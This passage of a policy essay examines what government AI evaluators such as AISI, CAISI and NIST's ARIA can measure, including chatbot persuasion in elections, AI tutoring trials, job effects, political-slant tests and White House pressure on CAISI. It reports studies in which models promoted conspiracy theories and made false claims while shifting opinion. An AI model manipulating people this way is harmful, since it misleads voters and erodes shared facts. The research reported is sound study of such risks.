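The third row uses a response rate from the 2026 midterms. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot. Another firm sent more than 3 million messages and got about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Even the 5% in the first row is therefore high for a campaign that has to start the conversation itself.

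In the last row, a weak effect shifts the vote more than a strong one because the chatbot already has an audience. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey that NPR cites, and the effect has no time to fade if they keep using them until election day. The row's figure of 0.5 rests on the assumptions that every user encounters the same political lean and that a one-point shift in opinion on an economic policy produces a one-point shift in the vote, so it is close to an upper limit for an effect of this size. Velez and colleagues' result is much less reassuring about a company that already has an audience than about campaigns that have to find one.

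The US midterms offer one way to check these estimates against real elections. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that political groups spent over $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, mostly on the Republican side, yet the Democrats won easily. Foreign campaigns apparently struggled to find real readers. Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful AI persuasion should have helped the Republicans beat their polls.

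This is decent evidence against a very large effect, although most of the money went on advertisements rather than conversations. It can't rule out a small effect. If polls miss by four points for other reasons, nobody will find a shift of 0.2 points in the results, so an evaluator that waited for an election to reveal the effect would probably miss it.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula adds up changes of opinion, but democracy could erode while that total stays at zero. If two parties use equally persuasive chatbots, the chatbots' effects on the vote may cancel out, but voters on both sides will still have heard more false claims. The total also excludes votes lost when a chatbot's mistake makes someone miss a deadline, because no opinion has changed.

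A separate problem is that AI models could undermine shared facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially increase belief as well as reduce it, and participants rated the models that argued for conspiracy theories as more informative than those that argued against them. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made their arguments for conspiracy theories much less persuasive. Developers can therefore reduce this problem, but only in models whose instructions they control.

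Effects on trust are harder to measure. The experts CNA interviewed thought the more lasting damage from AI campaigns might be division and distrust after the election, even if few votes changed. Someone who suspects that every political message comes from a machine may also stop listening to honest ones. A nine-minute experiment can't detect a decline in trust that would only show up over years of surveys, and AI would be only one of many possible causes.

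The concentration of power over information is the largest omission. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive models could decide which positions those models argue for. Those companies would gain influence even if every party and charity had equal access to their products. A voter's change of opinion in one experiment doesn't show who holds this power or whether anyone can take it from them.

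The formula also counts good persuasion as harm. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that moved opinion by 10 points with accurate evidence might have improved public debate. The size of the effect is therefore a poor measure of harm to democracy unless testers also check whether the claims were true and whether people knew who was making them.

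### What a security institute can test

In practice, AISI has already settled part of the argument about scope. The experiments for the *Science* paper ran from December 2024 to May 2025, so the institute continued them after its name changed in February. The persuasion work has an obvious security purpose, but the political-knowledge study does not, since it involves no attacker and no model acting against instructions, and it found that chatbots were helping people.

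Those studies are strong evidence that a technical evaluator can measure effects on public opinion. Its human influence team can already recruit participants, run control groups and check claims, and it doesn't need a different method for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four developers in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. An evaluator could repeat a benchmark like this as new models appear to see whether persuasive ability is growing.

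Running this test before a release would be awkward, because thousands of strangers would have to talk to a model that its developer wants to keep secret. The result would also be a weak predictor of how persuasive AI will be after the release. Prompts and post-training can increase persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power, and the *Science* study's model that can run on a laptop shows that the most persuasive system need not be the newest. On AISI's own criteria, persuasion is therefore a weaker candidate than cyberattacks for the limited testing time before a release, but a good subject for testing in the months afterwards.

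To detect a covert political lean in a popular product, testers would instead need to ask ordinary questions through many real accounts, as the Princeton researchers did, and repeat them after each update. An evaluator with a security-only remit would not do this work unless it suspected an attacker.

Experiments can also show which remedies work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had 1,500 people talk to persuasive chatbots that differed only in what their labels disclosed. One label followed the logic of the EU's rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people reduced its effect on them. A minister could write this disclosure into consumer or election law without deciding whether a biased chatbot counts as a threat to national security.

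## Measuring unequal outcomes and other effects that appear only in use

A company could release a tutoring app that explains fractions equally well to every child and still widen the gap between rich and poor pupils. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the app raises each user's test score by 0.3 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread. If 60% of richer pupils use it but only 20% of poorer ones do, the richer group gains 0.18 on average and the poorer group 0.06:

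average gain in a group = share of the group using the tool × average gain per user

This app would pass a bias test. The gap comes from who uses it, which depends on its price, whether a child has a device and whether schools give it to everyone. Pupils who use it can also gain different amounts, because one may practise with it while another copies its answers. An evaluator with only the model can't observe any of this.

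Evaluators can measure some factors that contribute to unequal outcomes before a model is released. They can ask it the same questions in English and Telugu, or check whether a Telugu speaker pays more for the same request. These tests show differences in quality and price, but people's outcomes also depend on their alternatives. An AI tutor that is slightly worse in Telugu might still help Telugu speakers more than English speakers if Telugu speakers have fewer teachers.

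To find out, researchers have to study people using AI. AI tutors are the best example so far because several teams have tested them in randomised trials, with very different results.

### Similar tutors, different results

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their lessons. Teachers introduced each topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini, and then led a discussion. The Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead of the others. That gain would move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile, and equals roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries.

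The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, though it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm to run the exams.

In Tennessee, an AI tutor seems to have added little to the gains from an online practice platform. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 middle schools for two years. Within each school, they randomly chose which grades would use the platform, Khan Academy, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions. Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier research suggests that Khan Academy produces similar gains without AI.

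Studies of AI in university courses have had mixed results. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their own courses, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated people for students to interview. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. But *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students with early access to AI in a course on mathematical proof did better only on their homework.

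| Setting | What students received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 12 schools | Teacher-led lessons with Gemini | +0.26 standard deviations after eight weeks |
| Tennessee, 18 schools | Khan Academy with an optional AI tutor | +0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year |
| 19 universities | AI tools designed by instructors | +0.32 standard deviations in exams without AI |
| One proof course, 153 students | Earlier access to AI support | Homework up 2.6 points; no significant change in an exam without AI |

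AI help can also do harm. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier trial in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. A minister who saw only that average wouldn't know that some uses of AI had made students worse at working alone.

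Li and colleagues credit their success to instructors' knowledge of their own students. This is plausible, and Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that the value of AI tutoring depends on how practice is organised. But the trials also differed in what the AI replaced. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the alternative was ordinary lessons. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software in at least some of their comparison sessions, so the tutor was compared with a stronger alternative. Because the trials differed in tools, students and alternatives, these results can't show how much each one mattered.

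### How an average gain can widen a gap

An average gain doesn't reveal who benefited. In this invented example, a tutor raises scores by 0.26 standard deviations overall, about as much as in Sierra Leone, but helps the stronger half of the students more:

| | Stronger half | Weaker half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the tutor | +0.80 | −0.80 | 1.60 |
| Gain from the tutor | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
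| Score with the tutor | +1.15 | −0.63 | 1.78 |

The average gain is (0.35 + 0.17) ÷ 2 = 0.26. Everybody has learned more, but the gap has grown by 0.18. If universities or employers select by rank, weaker students could get fewer places even though they know more mathematics than they would have without the tutor.

The real pattern in Sierra Leone was probably steeper. The benefit rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation higher a student started. If the relationship is linear, a student who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who began one below gained only about 0.06. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that new educational tools often widen gaps in achievement. They suspect that a lack of motivation, reading skills and digital skills held weaker students back, and they don't expect better models alone to solve the problem.

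Other trials found different patterns. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI mostly helped students in the middle of the range and had little effect on those at the top and bottom. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups of students, but their study could rule out only large differences.

Measuring how an effect differs between groups takes a larger study than measuring the average effect. In a simple trial that assigns individuals at random, estimating the difference in effect between two halves of the sample as precisely as the overall average effect takes about four times as many people. An evaluator that wants to know who gains therefore has to plan for a larger sample from the start.

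The Tennessee programme may have narrowed a gap anyway, because the district gave it only to students in remedial classes. Even a small, equal gain for all of them would bring them closer to classmates who didn't take part. Choosing who gets a tutor can therefore affect inequality as much as the tutor's design does, and a school district makes that choice long after a frontier evaluator has finished testing the model.

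### What usage records can reveal

Usage records help explain why a trial succeeded or failed. In Tennessee, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy later made the tutor open by default, but this did not detectably change how often students wrote to it.

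In Sierra Leone, by contrast, 69% of students in the Gemini classes used the tutor for at least the 12 hours Google had requested. Students tried to get direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini guided them with questions in 76% of its messages. These records make it more believable that the tutor contributed to the higher scores.

Records alone can't establish that a tool works, though. Oreopoulos and Low mention what another researcher calls the "5 percent problem": the best results for educational software often come from a small group of heavy users who chose to use it. Those students might have done well without it. Comparing them with everyone else would credit the software with the effects of their motivation.

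Asking users isn't a reliable substitute either. In the survey by Li and colleagues, students who said the AI tools had improved their course outnumbered those who said the tools had made it worse by 16 to 1. Yet the courses' ordinary evaluations showed no detectable improvement in satisfaction. Only 2,019 of the 4,898 students invited answered the survey, and those who liked the tools may have been more likely to reply.

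AISI has begun to monitor use on a much larger scale. In spring 2026, it published a method for tracking what AI agents do, with an analysis of 177,000 agent tools. Agents use these pieces of software to take actions such as searching a database or sending an email. A catalogue of tools can show which tasks people are preparing agents to do, and whether agents are moving into sensitive areas such as payments. To find out whether poorer customers get worse service as a result, AISI would also need to know who the agents serve and what happens to those people.

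The AI Security Institute plans to identify which groups are most at risk and how harm to individuals could build into a wider crisis, but it concentrates on harms it thinks it can track and reduce. Although this is a sensible way to spend a small budget, it favours harms that leave a clear record, such as fraud, over a slow change in who gets good advice.

Monitoring also can't settle whether a chatbot's advice improves people's wellbeing, another question on AISI's agenda. People often ask for advice because something has gone wrong, so those who use chatbots this way might be unhappier than others even if the advice helps them. A randomised trial with a later follow-up, like AISI's persuasion experiments, could separate the effect of the advice from that of the trouble that prompted it. Researchers would also need to check whether the benefits differ between groups, such as people who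 can afford a therapist and people who can't.

### NIST's attempt to combine three kinds of test

NIST, which houses the American evaluator, has tried to bring ordinary users into AI testing through a separate programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In its pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST tested them in three ways:

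- In model testing, evaluators sent a fixed set of prompts.
- In red-teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules.
- In field testing, people used the applications for an everyday task and then filled in a questionnaire.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A television guide had to avoid giving away plots, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. A travel planner had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods. A meal planner had to respect users' dietary needs, which NIST (2025) treated as a proxy for avoiding problems with personalisation, including harmful bias.

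Expert annotators then assessed 508 conversations. Even with such simple tasks, they didn't always know whether an application had broken a rule: before calibration, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements. NIST combined their assessments with the testers' own opinions into a risk score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning greater risk. It published three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
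|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each overall score is the worst of the three results beside it. The television guide looked safest when NIST used fixed prompts and riskiest when ordinary people used it, while the meal planner showed the reverse. This may be partly because the meal planner's eight fixed prompts included some awkward requests, such as one for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

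This disagreement is the pilot's most useful finding because it suggests that one kind of test can't replace another. The scores deserve less weight, since each application did a different task. *Branching Out* (2025) also cautions against using the scores to rank models because the pilot didn't account for measurement uncertainty.

ARIA also did not measure unequal outcomes. The published scores cover whether the applications were valid and reliable, and testing whether a meal planner forgets a nut allergy is a poor proxy for testing whether it serves some ethnic groups worse. The questionnaire asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, so it recorded their intentions rather than what happened. NIST had planned a "mini challenge" in which outside researchers would use the pilot's data to develop better measures of societal impact.

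ARIA has continued under the Trump administration, mainly as a source of methods for others. In early 2026, GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reported that ARIA isn't a certification programme and that agencies and industries will be able to adapt its scores to the risks they are willing to accept. NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations on 18 September 2026.

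A month earlier, NIST had released a related draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. Comments closed on 6 October. Each organisation chooses what to measure, so a school district that cares about equality could compare the effects on different groups of pupils, but a company with no interest in equality could leave it out.

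### Who gains and loses work

Effects on jobs are harder to study than effects on exam scores because no government can randomly assign AI to half of the economy. AISI has started with the smaller question of how much AI models increase productivity on common workplace tasks. In February 2026 it published a pilot study on this, conducted alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit.

A productivity study can show whether AI helps a worker finish a report faster, but who benefits depends on the employer. If AI lets four people do the work of five, the firm might produce more, cut prices, raise pay or lay someone off, and firms using the same model could choose differently. Unions, competition and employment law may influence that choice more than anything a laboratory can measure.

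Researchers can get closer to the distribution of gains by comparing changes over time. Li and colleagues did this with exam scores, and economists can apply the same method to employment. As an invented example, suppose that the number of jobs for workers under 25 falls by 8% in occupations that use a lot of AI and by 3% in other occupations:

estimated effect = −8% − (−3%) = −5 percentage points

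The estimate is right only if the two groups of occupations would have changed at the same rate without AI. If high interest rates hit software companies harder than hospitals, AI did not cause some of the five points. Researchers can check whether the groups changed at the same rate before AI spread, but they can't be sure that this would have continued.

They also have to keep track of people who drop out of the data. In Tennessee, students left remedial classes when their scores improved, and 40% of the sample had left by the last term. Oreopoulos and Low kept following them, because studying only those who remained would have excluded many of the programme's successes.

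Wage statistics have the opposite problem, since they can leave out the people whom AI has harmed. Suppose a firm employs five junior staff on £30,000 and five senior staff on £60,000, so average pay is £45,000. If the firm replaces three of the juniors with AI, the average rises to about £51,400, even though nobody has had a pay rise and three people have lost their income. Only records that follow individuals from one job to the next, or out of work, would show who lost out.

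Statistics offices, tax authorities and payroll companies hold such records, and AI developers know which tasks people give to their models. A frontier evaluator normally has neither kind of information, but it could test which tasks each new model can do reliably, so that economists know where to look for effects first.

AISI has also funded outside research on work. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced grants of up to £200,000 for 20 projects, including research on how automation affects operators' skills and on the risks of AI in local government decisions. These projects could find effects that employment figures miss, such as a worker keeping the same job and salary but losing the ability to do the work when the automated system fails.

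### Effects that arrive after the test

Most of this evidence comes too late for a government that tests models before release. The American framework gives agencies up to 30 days of early access, and the European Code suggests at least 20 working days for most of its tests. The Sierra Leone trial, which Google considered unusually fast, took nine weeks for the classroom phase alone. A gap in wages or careers could take years to appear.

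The product can also change before researchers finish. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the Sierra Leone trial, and the trial's report appeared five months after the lessons ended. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo after the Tennessee programme ended to start helping without being asked. Trials like these are therefore better evidence about ways of using AI than about any particular model.

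Some field testing can happen before release. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that evaluators can recruit people to use an unreleased system in a protected setting, and that the variety of their prompts makes it harder for a model to have learned the answers in advance. Such a test could show whether pupils ask a tutor for solutions and whether it gives them, which would have been a useful warning about unrestricted GPT-4. It wouldn't have predicted the problem in Tennessee, where Khanmigo behaved much as its designers intended but most students seldom asked it for help.

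Public bodies can learn more if they plan a study before a product spreads, because once everyone has it there is no comparison group left. Li and colleagues randomly chose which classes would get AI immediately and which would wait a term, so the second group provided a comparison without losing access for good. A school system that has bought an AI tutor could introduce it in a randomly chosen half of its schools in September and the rest in January, and could check the results separately for richer and poorer pupils.

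## Political pressure, independence and access to models

Few politicians care how a trial of an AI tutor turns out, but many would care whether a government body found that a popular chatbot favoured their opponents. Some defenders of a narrow remit therefore argue that a state evaluator should avoid such questions even if it can measure the answers.

### The neutrality argument

One argument is that a state evaluator should leave out tests of bias or misinformation because they depend on judgements that citizens dispute, such as which claims about immigration are misleading. Governments also have a stake in those judgements, since every government would like chatbots to describe its record favourably. Kyle came close to this view when he told Parliament that AISI's work didn't centre on deciding what counts as bias.

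The first premise is true of political slant but much weaker for hiring bias or voting rules, where testers can rely on equality law and official deadlines.

The second premise applies more widely, since a government also has a stake in the welfare case, where a finding of bias would embarrass the agency that runs the model. But that stake is a reason to keep ministers away from the testers, and it applies equally to a security test that embarrasses a defence ministry.

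Even where both premises hold, leaving a test out of one institute's remit keeps the government out of the judgement only if no other part of the government makes it. American policy since 2025 shows that another part can.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

On 23 July 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that a model should be nonpartisan and that its developer shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

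The order covers only what the government buys, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to everyone else. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued the detailed rules that December. They rely mostly on disclosure. A supplier has to provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests. If it ends a contract because the supplier won't comply, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model.

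The United States has therefore kept the political slant of American chatbots out of its evaluator's remit, but government officials who buy software now judge it instead. Most of them know less about measurement than CAISI's staff do. They may also find that the two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, conflict. If one party accepts that human activity is the main cause of global warming and the other rejects it, a truthful answer will seem partisan to somebody.

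On the day of the order, the White House also published its AI Action Plan. In it, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. In the same part of the plan, it directed CAISI to study Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", as Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, reminded the commerce secretary in a letter. The administration wanted less attention to misinformation in general and more to misleading claims from one foreign government. Someone who accepts the neutrality argument might welcome the deletion by itself, since it takes a disputed word out of a government document.

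### Scoring Chinese models for official narratives

CAISI published its first results of this kind in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" official narratives as the American models did. The test used politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

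In November 2025, CAISI applied an expanded version to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, and published the results a month later. It defined a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. For instance, an answer that agreed with two of the ten talking points linked to a question would score 20%. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

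The DeepSeek report included a test of political content, run by a security body. Someone had to decide which statements were party talking points and which of those were misleading. The government also had a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to declare that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

None of this makes the findings wrong. The comparison between languages is particularly good evidence because it holds the model and the type of question constant. Even if some items on the list are fair comment, that doesn't explain why Kimi agrees with so many more of them in Chinese. So a state evaluator that is far from neutral can still produce useful evidence about political content if it designs the comparison well.

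Another problem is that the remit directs the centre to look for foreign influence only in adversaries' systems. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that researchers found two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. She also describes a study in *Nature* that found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence models' answers about China. CAISI included American models in its tests, but as a yardstick for the Chinese ones. A model developed outside China can still repeat Chinese state media, so a test organised by nationality may miss some of the influence it is meant to find.

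### How developers measure political slant

Developers have built their own tests of slant in domestic politics. In November 2025, Anthropic published one with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Testers ask a model to argue for a policy and then for the opposing one, and a second model judges whether the two answers show equal depth and quality. The test also counts refusals and checks whether answers acknowledge opposing views. Anthropic's two models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, a little below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

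OpenAI had described a different method a month earlier. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in ways that ran from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model then looked for five faults:

- the model presents political opinions as its own;
- it covers only one side of a question;
- it amplifies the user's political anger;
- it dismisses the user's view;
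- it refuses to engage without good reason.

OpenAI found that its models stayed close to neutral on mildly worded questions and did worse on emotionally charged ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, 0.01% of them is 100,000. The rate among political answers must also be higher, because most questions have nothing to do with politics.

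People can dispute these measures on several grounds. Each company chose its own topics and used its own model as the main grader, although Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader and got broadly similar results. A more basic objection is that a model can treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate. A model that argues equally well for and against the safety of vaccines would do well on a paired test but serve patients badly. To avoid this, testers have to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, which is often what the parties disagree about.

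Models' political answers also depend on the format of the question. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models answered differently when they had to pick from a list than when they could answer freely. Many earlier claims about the politics of chatbots relied on such lists.

To avoid defining neutrality themselves, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans in a 2025 study to judge answers from 24 models on 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a leftward slant in most cases. A government could use this method without any official having to define neutrality, which makes it the best answer so far to the first premise of the neutrality argument. However, a model could improve its score by softening an accurate answer that many people dislike.

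The neutrality argument therefore has some force against a state body that would certify chatbots as politically neutral, but much less against one that publishes several measures of neutrality and explains what each leaves out.

### What CAISSI stopped publishing

Avoiding disputed subjects does not appear to have protected the American centre from political pressure. Its remit covers neither bias nor misinformation at home. Yet in June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented Trump's new order on frontier models, according to people familiar with the matter. Their account appeared in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued testing models internally.

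The Commerce Department's web page announcing the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared within a week, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered its removal.

Later accounts often run together the general halt and the end of the tests for Chinese narratives. The centre's publications, listed here by release date, show that these happened at different times:

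| Date | Event | Results on official Chinese narratives |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models | Yes |
| December 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | No |
| June 2026 | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing assessments | – |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI | No |

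CAISI's (2026) report on DeepSeek V4 Pro included no results on propaganda narratives, although no one had yet ordered a halt. It covered cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Khanna asked in August why the centre had stopped reporting results on propaganda and whether it would test for it in future. The administration has given no public explanation, so it isn't clear whether the centre dropped the test or ran it and didn't publish the results.

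The halt on assessments was also shorter than it first appeared, at least for Chinese models. Less than six weeks after the Journal's report, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page study of a model from another Beijing company. The study covers the model's general and cyber capabilities, its resistance to hijacking, and its safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on 12 August.

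ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre published two assessments in July, so the claim is too broad for that month, though it may well be accurate for the months since August. Both assessments were about Chinese models and included American ones for comparison. The public therefore learned how well Z.ai's safeguards worked, but got no similar report devoted to a new American model, although far more Americans use American models.

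### Leadership, money and the White House

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House forced out Collin Burns four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed him once they realised he had previously worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since.

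Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices as well. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

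CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress and has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Published comparisons with Britain's AISI differ depending on whether they count the loan. AISI's £66 million a year is more than eight times what CAISI gets from Congress, but a little under six times its total with the loan. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

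The centre had little influence over the year's biggest decisions about American models, even though these concerned security. When the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall reportedly received a briefing on one model's capabilities, and his office seems to have tested it. But Transformer reports that presidential advisers and cabinet members decided the outcome. Neither they nor the developers had any legal duty to listen to the centre.

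The narrow remit may have made outside control easier. Findings about hacking ability are valuable to intelligence agencies and can help attackers, so officials have a reason to keep them secret. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* cites Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, who argues that treating model safety as national security invites secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The administration's conduct over its testing framework supports his argument. It agreed in September to settle a freedom of information lawsuit, then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

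A defender of the narrow remit can reply that a centre with a programme on bias would have fared worse, and might not have survived. Lutnick's complaints about censorship in 2025 make this plausible. The centre's security work has also won it support in both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House in June to ask that the centre be allowed to publish again, seven weeks before Khanna sent his letter. Both men emphasised its work on Chinese models. They would probably not have agreed so readily about a study of whether American chatbots lean left.

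A narrow remit probably helps an evaluator keep its political support, but its independence depends more on who appoints the director, who can stop a report and whether the body is established in law. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre and its duties into statute and raise its funding to $20 million. AISI also lacks this legal protection, since it remains part of a government department, but its ministers have so far given it more freedom to publish than the centre has.

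### The interruption of British access

In September 2026, AISI found that its access to models depended on a foreign government as well as on developers. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. The request came from Cairncross's office, which had also been involved in the June halt. A senior official explained that the companies were American and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

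The effect on testing is harder to establish. AISI already lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before the request became public. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the new refusal as Anthropic's second in a month, but ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House reversed its position after 17 days. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so his statement doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The Indian Express reported that he also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

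Nothing in these accounts suggests that AISI's research on persuasion or emotional dependence influenced the request. The official cited security and nationality. An institute that tested only for cyberattacks would have received the same treatment, perhaps sooner, because Washington most wants to control models that can break into networks.

### Whether societal tests would cost an evaluator its access

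Another argument for a narrow remit is that developers will stop cooperating with an institute that embarrasses them. They volunteer for weapons tests because they don't want to help terrorists and because government experts know things they don't. A report that a model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names would bring them bad headlines and possibly lawsuits. AISI, unlike the EU's AI Office, has no legal right to see models, so a developer could stop sending it new ones.

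The argument is strongest when it concerns the kind of access each test needs. For its study of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the Chinese model with versions of American models that had some of their safeguards switched off. Outsiders can't get these versions without the developer's help, whereas a paired CV test for bias needs only the ordinary product. A developer angry about a bias report therefore couldn't easily prevent the next one, but it could retaliate by withdrawing the special versions that the weapons and cyber teams rely on.

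There is no public case of a developer cutting off a government evaluator over a societal test. The developers agreed to work with AISI in 2023, when its published plans included bias and effects on democracy. The institute has since helped publish research showing that their chatbots can change political opinions and make false claims while doing so, and it kept its early access to leading models.

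Companies also tolerate embarrassing findings about security. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found. Both companies now publish their own scores for political slant, so they are willing to address that subject publicly.

This record doesn't rule out the risk. AISI has published few findings that single out one company's unreleased model for a societal harm, so developers have had little reason to retaliate. A refusal might also never become public. The employee's remark to Reuel and colleagues that the company downplays bias suggests that at least some developers would be reluctant to cooperate with this work.

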